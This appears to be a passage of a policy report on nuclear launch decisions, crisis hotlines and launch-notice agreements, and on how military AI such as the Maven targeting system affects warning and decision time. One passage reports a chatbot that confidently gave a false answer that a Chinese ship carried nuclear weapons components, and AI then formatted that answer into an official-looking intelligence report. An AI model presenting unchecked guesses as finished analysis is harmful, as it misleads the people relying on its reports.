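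They tested this with a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's sensors detect the NATO action. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this system is switched on. Unlike Perimeter, it would use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion.

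The first experiment in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), run in September 2023, randomly assigned 800 members of the British public to read about either an automated or a human-controlled Russian threat. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance that Russia would carry it out about 12 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's red line (20%, compared with 10.9%). A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. People again found the automated threat more credible, but it no longer made them significantly less willing to cross the line.

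In October 2024 they put both versions to 117 members of Parliament. On average, the MPs estimated the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon at 39.1% for the automated threat and 38.5% for the human-controlled one, not a significant difference. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

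The experiments also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake if NATO respected the line. In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of this risk by about 13 percentage points, slightly more than it raised their estimate of the risk of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line. The MPs put the risk of a mistake at 28.2% with automation and 26.3% without it. By their estimates, crossing the line added about 11 points to the risk of nuclear use with automation and 12 without it. By Baliga and colleagues' measure of the effective penalty, automation did not strengthen the threat, although it may still have frightened people into caution.

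A threat of this kind would also be harder to believe in real life. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a country probably wouldn't share the system's source code and could bluff about having switched it on. Bluffing might bring some of the benefit without the danger. They think most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, and they warn NATO countries against doing so.

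A real system would have to be extraordinarily reliable for the gain in credibility to be worth the risk. Suppose that automation halved the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. It would reduce the overall chance of war only if it added less than one mistaken launch every 2,000 years. If its sensors and computers produced two convincing false alarms a year, as in the earlier calculation about shared equipment, the software would have to launch on fewer than one in 4,000 of them to stay within that limit. Nobody could test it under the conditions of a real nuclear attack, and no officer could stop a mistaken launch.

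Countries that doubt their weapons would survive an attack are the most likely to accept the risk of automating retaliation, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). A government confident in its submarines has less reason to do so, or to launch on warning, but that confidence could fade if AI makes submarines easier to find.

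## Hotlines, accident agreements and launch notices

A government that can delay retaliation because it has submarines can use the time to ask the suspected attacker what happened. In October 1962, when the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to war, their leaders had no quick way to ask each other such questions.

### The Cuban missile crisis and the hotline

At 4:43 p.m. Moscow time (9:43 a.m. in Washington) on 26 October, a messenger brought the American embassy a long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggesting a way out of the crisis. According to the heading of *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), the embassy translated the letter and cabled it at 7 p.m. (noon in Washington), and the White House received it at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, eleven and a half hours after it had reached the embassy.

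Both leaders turned to public announcements because they were faster. When Khrushchev agreed over the radio on 28 October to remove the missiles, Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered the broadcast before the official text had reached him. The day before, an American plane sampling the air for traces of Soviet nuclear tests had flown over the Soviet far east, and Khrushchev had complained that such a plane could easily be taken for a nuclear bomber. Kennedy also replied to this complaint, saying that the plane was unarmed and that the pilot had made a serious navigational error. His explanation came a day after the flight, too late to help if Soviet officers had thought the plane was attacking.

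Schelling was one of the first to propose a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders, in 1958, according to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017). The two governments were already discussing the idea in 1962, but signed an agreement only in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown why they needed one. They chose a teletype, which sends typed text, rather than the red telephone shown in popular films, because they feared that a telephone would encourage hasty or emotional remarks and mistranslation.

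The hotline carried its first substantive message on 5 June 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and Washington and Moscow exchanged 20 messages during the war (the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*). On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 of its crew. American commanders ordered eight armed aircraft and a fighter escort to defend it, according to documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Soviet or Egyptian officers might have concluded that the United States was joining the war, so President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, about the attack over the hotline, and American diplomats explained what the aircraft were for. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had.

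Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson's replies were calm and the war ended that day, but Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, because leaders can exchange messages before they hear from slower sources they need. Moscow had told a KGB officer to find out informally how the United States would react to Soviet intervention, but he met his American contact too late for the answer to affect the leaders' exchange.

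The U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis*, a paper from about 1977, estimated that a short message approved by the president could reach Moscow by hotline within five minutes. Translating an incoming message took about ten. If Soviet translators worked at the same speed, a question and its answer would take half an hour, not counting time to think. A long-range missile takes about as long to arrive. The hotline could help explain a stray aircraft or a single explosion, but a president who meant to launch on warning would have to decide before the answer came.

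### Accidents, code words and incidents at sea

The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), usually called the accidents agreement, obliges the United States and the Soviet Union (now Russia) to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The government that owns the weapon must try to disable or destroy it before it does damage. Each side must also immediately report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems and any sign of interference with those systems. Urgent messages go over the hotline.

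In September 1976 the two sides agreed on code words to make these messages faster. American officials used the term NUCFLASH for the most urgent nuclear incidents, and the arrangement became known by that name. It took effect in March 1977, but the text remained unpublished until the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Each government held the full text of six messages in advance, so the sender had to transmit only one word and a number:

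| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident may involve a nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | Our warning systems have detected unidentified objects |
| ATOM 333 | Someone is interfering with our warning systems or their communications |
| ATOM 444 | A failed launch has sent a missile without a nuclear weapon in a direction you could misinterpret |
| ATOM 555 | We have detected an unexplained nuclear incident and want you to clarify it, so that we do not misinterpret your actions |
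| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred, and we do not want you to misinterpret our actions |

Codes 222, 333 and 555 are requests for help, and the recipient must urgently send whatever relevant information it has. With the other three, the sender promises details and the recipient replies as it sees fit. The codes save time on drafting and translation, but whoever answers still has to explain what happened, which nobody can write beforehand.

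The duty to report a warning also applies only if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war, and each government judges that for itself. The simulated attack that appeared on American screens in November 1979 alarmed Moscow, but the National Security Archive found that the Soviet leadership did not complain until five days later. It did so through its ambassador, after reading press reports that top American leaders had not heard of the warning at the time. The United States called parts of the complaint "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow replied that this was not satisfactory. The agreement arguably did not apply, since no sensor had detected anything, but a short explanation on the day of the false alarm might have prevented the quarrel.

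At sea, captains had to reassure each other without waiting for their capitals. American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed one another in the 1960s, sometimes collided, and practised attacks by pointing weapons at each other. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area*, summarises the rules of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships must keep clear of each other and of each other's formations, and must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes. They tell each other what they are doing with agreed signals. After a collision, the navies exchange information through their attachés, and they meet every year to review incidents. A navy must also announce dangerous activities on the high seas in advance through the standard warnings to ships and aircraft, usually three to five days ahead. (Horowitz suggests using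 the agreement as a model for one on autonomous weapons.)

The ban on simulated attacks is useful even if neither navy trusts the other. If ships regularly aim their missiles at each other in simulated attacks, a captain cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one. Once both navies have stopped doing this, a ship aiming its missiles is much stronger evidence of danger.

### Risk reduction centres and launch notices

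In the early 1980s Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly watch for nuclear incidents around the clock and manage any that occurred. In 1987 the two governments agreed to a more limited arrangement, in which each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the defence ministry, linked by satellite. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), the centres mainly exchange the notices that arms control treaties require and have no role in managing crises. Either side may also send other messages as a sign of goodwill.

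The American center used that option on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised the alert level of its forces after the terrorist attacks, and a military link between the Pentagon and Moscow was down. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage sent a message through the center announcing the alert and adding, "This is not directed at Russia". The staff could send it at once because they used the line every day. President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day, and he offered help. It is hard to say how much the message mattered, because neither government was behind the attacks and Putin had other reasons to believe it.

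Missile tests are the most common reason for such notices. The 1971 agreement required warning of a test only if the missile would leave the country's territory toward the other side. It did not cover the Soviet launches of March 1980, which led to an American threat assessment even though the missiles landed in Kamchatka. Notices under the Incidents at Sea Agreement could warn of a danger zone without mentioning a missile. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) explains that Washington and Moscow closed these gaps by requiring notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

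The notice must go through the risk reduction centres at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, the launch area and the coordinates of the impact area. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay needs no new message. For a submarine, the launch area can be as large as a quarter of an ocean, which lets warning officers check a launch against the notice without revealing the submarine's position beforehand.

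India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 2005 for tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles. Each must give at least three days' notice of a five-day launch window, through the foreign ministries and high commissions (embassies). Neither may launch a test missile within 40 kilometres of the border or the line that divides Kashmir, or aim it to land within 75 kilometres of them. A separate 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of any accident involving nuclear weapons that could spread radiation or create a risk of nuclear war. Neither agreement covers tests or accidents involving conventional cruise missiles.

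### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia's foreign ministry weeks earlier through the usual procedure. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons still unknown, so the officers running the early warning system did not know about the launch.

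The rocket was larger than those Norway had launched before. On Russian radar, its fast climb and separating stages resembled those of a missile fired from an American submarine in the Norwegian Sea. Such a missile could reach Moscow in about a quarter of an hour, and Russian planners had long feared that a single warhead exploding high above the country would blind their radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase let him confer with his commanders and authorise a launch. Within minutes the tracking data showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia, and it came down near the Arctic islands of Svalbard.

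Gottemoeller and Zhukov call this perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls so far, and write that Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. There is good evidence that the alarm reached him, because he told reporters the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. It is much less certain how close he came to ordering anything. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to look like a vigilant commander. A single rocket was also weak evidence of an American attack, especially when relations were fairly good.

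The case does show that a notice is of little use if it doesn't reach the people who need it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov assume that the Russian risk reduction centre would have delivered it, which is plausible because the centre is part of the defence ministry. But the centre would still have had to pass the notice to the radar crews, and the crews would have had to match it to the rocket on their screens. Nobody had had a reason to check that last step, because the procedure had worked for smaller rockets.

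### The BrahMos launch, 2022

In the evening of 9 March 2022 the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, into Pakistan. It carried no live warhead and hurt nobody. The public statements of the two governments give this sequence, with the times of day as Pakistan reported them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 6:43 p.m. | Pakistan's air defence centre detects a fast object over India |
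| 9 March, 6:50 p.m. | The missile crashes near Mian Channu, after flying 124 km inside Pakistan |
| 10 March | Pakistan's military spokesman announces the intrusion and asks India to explain it |
| 11 March | India says that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance caused an accidental firing, and expresses regret |
| 12 March | Pakistan demands a joint investigation and asks why India did not inform it immediately |
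| 23 August | India dismisses three air force officers for not following procedures |

Pakistan's officers knew almost at once where the missile had come from, because they had tracked it from near the Indian town of Sirsa as it headed south-west inside India and then turned towards Pakistan. They didn't know whether the launch was deliberate. The Indian unit knew immediately that it had lost a missile. The air force later told a court that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached, which made the launch possible.

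The heads of military operations in the Indian and Pakistani armies have had a hotline since 1971, but there is no sign that India used it to report the accident. Pakistan complained about this, and India has never explained its silence. India may have wanted to find out what had happened before admitting anything, but it needed no investigation to say that the launch was a mistake and that no other missile was coming.

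Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed officials, that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something seemed amiss. Pakistan has not confirmed this, but its restraint is easy to understand either way. A single missile had landed in a field of no military value without exploding, there was no crisis at the time, and no Indian attack followed. The missile was in Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes, so it had already come down by the time senior leaders could discuss it, and they lost nothing by waiting.

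The incident is therefore encouraging about Pakistan's judgement but worrying about the channels. Pakistan decided how to respond two days before India explained the launch, using only its own radar tracks and the wreckage. The same accident would have been harder to dismiss during the fighting of May 2025, when India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases. Pakistan also could not have told from a radar track whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

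### Why believe an enemy's denial?

A government that has just launched a surprise attack would like its victim to think the attack was an accident. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the recipient can't check it. The objection to hotlines is that denials are cheap talk, and a hotline only delivers them faster.

The value of a denial depends on how much more likely an innocent government is to send it than a guilty one is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victim of a stray missile puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20%. An innocent government would deny it 95% of the time, and an attacker 80% of the time. The denial lowers the victim's estimate only to about 17%. If the message instead contains details that an innocent government could supply convincingly 95% of the time but an attacker only 10% of the time, the estimate falls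 to under 3%.

Details help most when the recipient can compare them with its own evidence. In June 1967 Egypt accused American aircraft of joining Israel's attack, and Soviet media repeated the charge. Johnson denied it over the hotline and reminded Kosygin that the Soviet navy knew where the American carriers were. According to Simon and Simon, Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean whether American planes had taken part. They had not, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson, so American officials kept disputing a charge Moscow had already dropped.

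A message is also more believable when sending it harms the sender. A government that admits to losing control of a missile embarrasses itself, and one that grounds its bombers or lets inspectors examine a launcher gives up some of its ability to attack. India's admission in 2022 was credible partly because it was humiliating. But the absence of any further attack was better evidence, and it didn't depend on India's word.

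Officers can also check advance notices repeatedly. If a notified missile takes off when expected and lands in the area given, the next notice deserves more trust. An attacker could still hide a first launch behind a notified test, but not a large attack, and a missile that left the announced path would reveal the deception. The secure line lets each government confirm that a message comes from the other. It cannot show that the message is true, but it makes it harder for a third party to forge a threat or a confession.

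A state can usually support a claim that a launch was an accident more easily than a claim that it was not responsible for an attack. If it has fired a missile by accident, it can identify the missile and show that no others are flying. A state falsely accused of smuggling a bomb into a harbour, or of breaking into a warning network, has to prove that it did nothing. It could reveal where its submarines were or hand over its hackers' records, but either would expose secrets that its enemy might use. It might not even know whether it was responsible, if one of its own units acted without orders. A hotline therefore protects better against accidents than against a catalytic war, in which a third party has prepared the evidence against the accused.

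### Which channels are left in 2026

The 1971 accidents agreement and the agreements of 1987 and 1988 have no end date and didn't depend on New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under that treaty. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would continue to give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and most of the routine notifications have ended for good.

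The link between the risk reduction centres stayed in use after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Gottemoeller and Zhukov found that staff still tested it every two hours in 2023. In November 2024 Russia used it to notify the United States about half an hour before firing Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received the notice. The 1988 agreement does not require notice for missiles of that range, but without it American officers might have wondered where the missile was going and whether its warheads were nuclear.

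The leaders' hotline also remains in place, but outsiders know little about its use. President Obama sent a message over it in October 2016 warning Putin not to use hackers to disrupt the American election, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*. A Kremlin spokesman said in November 2024 that the secure line existed but was not then in use. Presidents Trump and Putin have since spoken openly by telephone, and in February 2026 their governments agreed to resume high-level dialogue between their armed forces. India and Pakistan still have a hotline between their military operations chiefs, who used it on 10 May 2025 to arrange the ceasefire.

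The United States and China agreed to set up a line between their leaders in 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, and they adopted rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft in 2014. By the end of 2025 they still had no agreement on launch notices like that of 1988, although China gave Washington some notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Unwillingness to answer has been more of a problem than equipment. China broke off several military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to resume military contacts in November 2023, and the two defence chiefs agreed to set up further channels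 in November 2025. Beijing has tended to treat such contacts as a favour it can withdraw when relations are bad, so they may fail in a crisis, when Washington most wants them.

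## How AI changes the time available for a decision

AI can affect how soon officers recognise an attack, how carefully they check it, and how much a government expects to lose by waiting. It does not change the flight time of a warhead from a Russian silo, which will still take about half an hour to reach the United States.

Most of the evidence so far comes from conventional war. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that bringing AI into nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" at the US Defense Department, which is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The only nuclear project they mention uses AI to protect command networks from hackers.

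### Faster conventional war

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to help officers choose targets. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That was ten times what had been possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Senior officials said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In an earlier army demonstration, 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026)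 reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

A nuclear power facing a campaign at this speed might fear losing before its leaders could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz suggests that it might then give commanders advance authority to launch, or plan to launch on warning. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, adds in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An attacker waging a fast conventional campaign could therefore destroy part of a country's nuclear forces unintentionally.

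The war shows that AI can speed up an air campaign, but it doesn't show how a nuclear-armed victim would react, because Iran had no nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes that nuclear powers have always planned for conventional defeat, often under severe time pressure, and that even a rapid defeat need not disable their deterrent. A country that has 1,000 targets hit in a day can still delay a decision on nuclear retaliation if its nuclear-armed submarines are safe.

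Ukraine's attacks on Russia come closer to the feared case. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine put more emphasis on the threat of air attack, including by drones, but Russia has not used a nuclear weapon. This is some evidence that leaders can face such attacks without rushing their decisions, although the strikes were occasional and left most of Russia's nuclear forces untouched.

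### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in March President Trump said he thought Iran had done it. But newspapers including The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month that a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States at fault.

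The mistake began with old records in American databases, which listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Guard had a base next door. By 2017 builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances that separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Sources told the New York Times, as quoted by Futurism, that officers at US Central Command then worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

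Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that overreliance on Maven was one of several failures. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected the software to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The pace of the campaign also left less time for extra confirmation. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the strike.

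The error was therefore in the data before Maven processed it. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who also blamed people. Nobody has shown that a slower team without AI would have spared the school. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners mislocated a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. In October 2026 the Pentagon's report was still unpublished and AI's role was unresolved, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

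Software could also have caught the mistake. Some targeting experts want an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps, which would send anomalies to a person for review, according to The Decoder. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and these have reportedly caught some already. Better checking does not follow automatically from faster targeting, however. In Somalia, an early testing ground for military AI, civilian harm rose after the United States began using it, and Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that the technology had reduced the harm. (A rise alone does not show that AI caused it.)

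### When a summary replaces a check

In another incident during the Iran war, the United States nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays the account of four people who spoke to CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and wrongly answered that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials re-examined the evidence and called off the operation.

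One source said the report "almost started a war". That is probably an exaggeration, since China could have responded to a boarding with protests. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The dispute lasted several weeks and ended after an inspection in a Saudi port found none. The 2026 case is worrying mainly because a chatbot's guess looked like the finished work of several analysts. Officers who read a report in the usual format had reason to assume that someone had already checked it.

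Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator while doing other tasks. Some students had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention and what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students had learned in training that the gauges were always right.

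When the aid failed to report an event, the students who relied on it missed the event 41% of the time. Students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time. If the officials' account of Minab is right, the officers who expected Maven to flag old records made the first kind of mistake, because they took the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong.

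Professionals make mistakes similar to those of students in a simulator, though warning officers have more training and much more at stake. In 2003 American crews trusted the Patriot air defence system when it misidentified two friendly aircraft, and the missiles killed three airmen. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too distrustful of it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

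Automation bias can cancel the benefit of better software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system produces ten false alarms a year and officers catch 95% of them, so an average of 0.5 a year get past them. New software cuts the false alarms to one a year, but the officers come to trust it and catch only 40%. Now an average of 0.6 a year get past them, slightly more than before. Officers in a hurry are especially likely to trust the software too much. SIPRI notes that even people who fully understand a system may have no time to assess its output.

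### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines and mobile missile launchers are hard to destroy because an attacker doesn't know where they are. AI may help find them, which would make waiting look less safe to the country that owns them. Software could combine satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence quickly enough to follow a launcher almost continuously. At sea, a navy could put sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Horowitz also describes a US Navy research effort, Task Force Ocean, that tried to train software to track better than people can.

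Publicly known achievements are more modest. During the Iran war, Chinese companies tracked American aircraft carriers on their way to the Middle East, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). But carriers are large and sail on the surface, and nobody has publicly shown that they can track missile submarines in this way. Underwater drones would have to be quiet, stay at sea for long periods and send messages through water, which blocks most radio signals. Horowitz thinks these limits, and the huge number of sensors required, will make real-time tracking difficult even where submarines must pass through known chokepoints. On land, an attacker would have to locate all the launchers at once and hit each one before it drove away.

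Better tracking would threaten small arsenals first. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, and that the attempts are independent. A country with 100 launchers would expect to keep ten, and would have only about one chance in 38,000 of losing them all. A country with ten launchers would have a 35% chance of losing them all, and so only a 65% chance of being able to retaliate. In the earlier example of a defender looking for a second piece of evidence, waiting was worthwhile only if that chance was above about 68%. The same technology could therefore leave a large nuclear power free to wait while pushing a small one to hurry. (If the attacker could find every launcher by breaking into one command network, the attempts would not be independent and a large force would be less safe than it looks.)

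SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, and smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, to be more vulnerable. Governments may also react before the technology works. SIPRI thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous. More missiles would make it safer for China to wait, but the accompanying move towards launch on warning would give its leaders less time to decide.

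### Believing that the rival is faster

A government may hurry because it believes its rival's machines will act first, whether or not they can. This is a version of Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

The United States and China have given each other reasons for such a belief. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force, with AI supporting everything from planning campaigns to executing strikes. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, has issued a notice seeking software that will combine data on space operations automatically and "expedite decision velocity". The security company Recorded Future (2025) found Chinese patent applications for using generative AI to process satellite images and write intelligence reports. One, filed in December 2024, proposed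 a military language model that would support every phase of intelligence work.

Slogans and patents are weak evidence of what either military can do. A cautious rival planner may still assume the worst, because outsiders can rarely see how much of a system is automatic. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball predicts that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement, and that commanders under pressure may have to choose from a menu of options generated by an algorithm. But no government is yet publicly known to have shortened its nuclear procedures because it thought a rival's AI was faster. A country whose forces can survive an attack would lose little by being a few minutes slower.

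### How AI could give leaders more time

Software that recognises an attack sooner would leave leaders more of that half hour to decide. Horowitz argues that this could relieve the pressure on them and let them think more slowly and carefully.

In Blair's timeline of a Russian missile attack, U.S. warning teams take three minutes to make their assessment and the president has seven minutes to decide. If software cut the assessment to 30 seconds and nothing else changed, the president would have nine and a half minutes.

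All of the extra time would come at the start, however, before ground radars could detect the missiles. The president could use it to get advisers on the line and ask questions, but the radars, which provide the second kind of evidence, would detect the missiles no sooner. The president would still have only two to seven minutes after they confirmed the attack.

AI could save far more time by preventing a false alarm from reaching the president. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor.

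Such tools might have helped with several Cold War alarms. Software that compared radar tracks with a catalogue of objects in orbit might have identified the falling rocket body of October 1979. A computer could have detected at once that the false numbers of June 1980 differed between command posts. But AI that analysed only the warning display would probably have classed the simulated attack of November 1979 as real. Software can also fail at the job it was installed to do, as NORAD's did on 6 June 1980.

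The Pentagon's current plans focus on combining data. According to Agahi, the Defense Innovation Unit announced in September 2026 that it wanted AI to combine information from satellites, radars and other sources, identify possible space and missile threats, and find connections that analysts might miss. In February, it had asked industry for cheap sensors that can track ballistic and hypersonic missiles and distinguish decoys from real threats, with a demonstration in orbit planned within two years (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*). These projects are still in development, and people still interpret what today's partly automated warning systems detect.

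Combining the data could recreate the weakness of NORAD's shared equipment. If one program turns the satellite and radar data into a single judgement, an error in that program could look like agreement between the sensors. Officers would still need to see the separate data and have enough time and training to use them.

### Training on attacks that have never happened

Militaries have recorded many missile tests and space launches, so software can learn what a launch looks like, but no one has recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train warning software on simulated attacks, which increases the risk of a hidden flaw. A simulation contains its designers' guesses about how an enemy would behave. If they assume that any real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, the software may classify a small one as a false alarm. If they include attacks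 with five missiles, the software may give more weight to an error like the one Petrov faced than he did.

Developers can measure false alarms by running new software alongside the old system without acting on its warnings, but this takes a long time. If false alarms arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. Ten years without a false alarm would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates higher than about one every three years. It would take 300 years without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that the rate was below one a century. Developers could save time by replaying old sensor data, but those recordings would not contain new kinds of missile or new kinds of fault. Developers can measure how often the software would miss a real attack only in a simulation.

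An enemy might also feed the software false signals or tamper with its training data. SIPRI notes that AI may be good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, because the missile obeys physical laws, but can fail when it has to infer intentions from actions. AI may therefore be more useful for determining whether a missile is coming than for judging whether anyone meant to fire it.

### Trust and confidence in a second strike

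Horowitz argues that both the optimists and the pessimists about AI could be right, at different times. People often expect too much of a new technology, and if a military deploys it at that stage, automation bias is a serious danger. Accidents and disappointments then reduce their trust even as the technology improves, so an officer might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. With more experience, people's trust comes to match the quality of the technology. As an example of excessive distrust, Horowitz cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. He adds that a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, because it guards against automation bias.

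The Chinese ship incident fits the early period of excessive trust, and so does the officials' account of Minab. But the theory is difficult to test. Without a separate measure of how good a system is and how good its users think it is, almost any accident can count as evidence of excessive trust and almost any refusal as evidence of excessive distrust. The theory also assumes that users have time to learn a system's weaknesses. If developers replace the software every few months, experience with one version may be a poor guide to the next.

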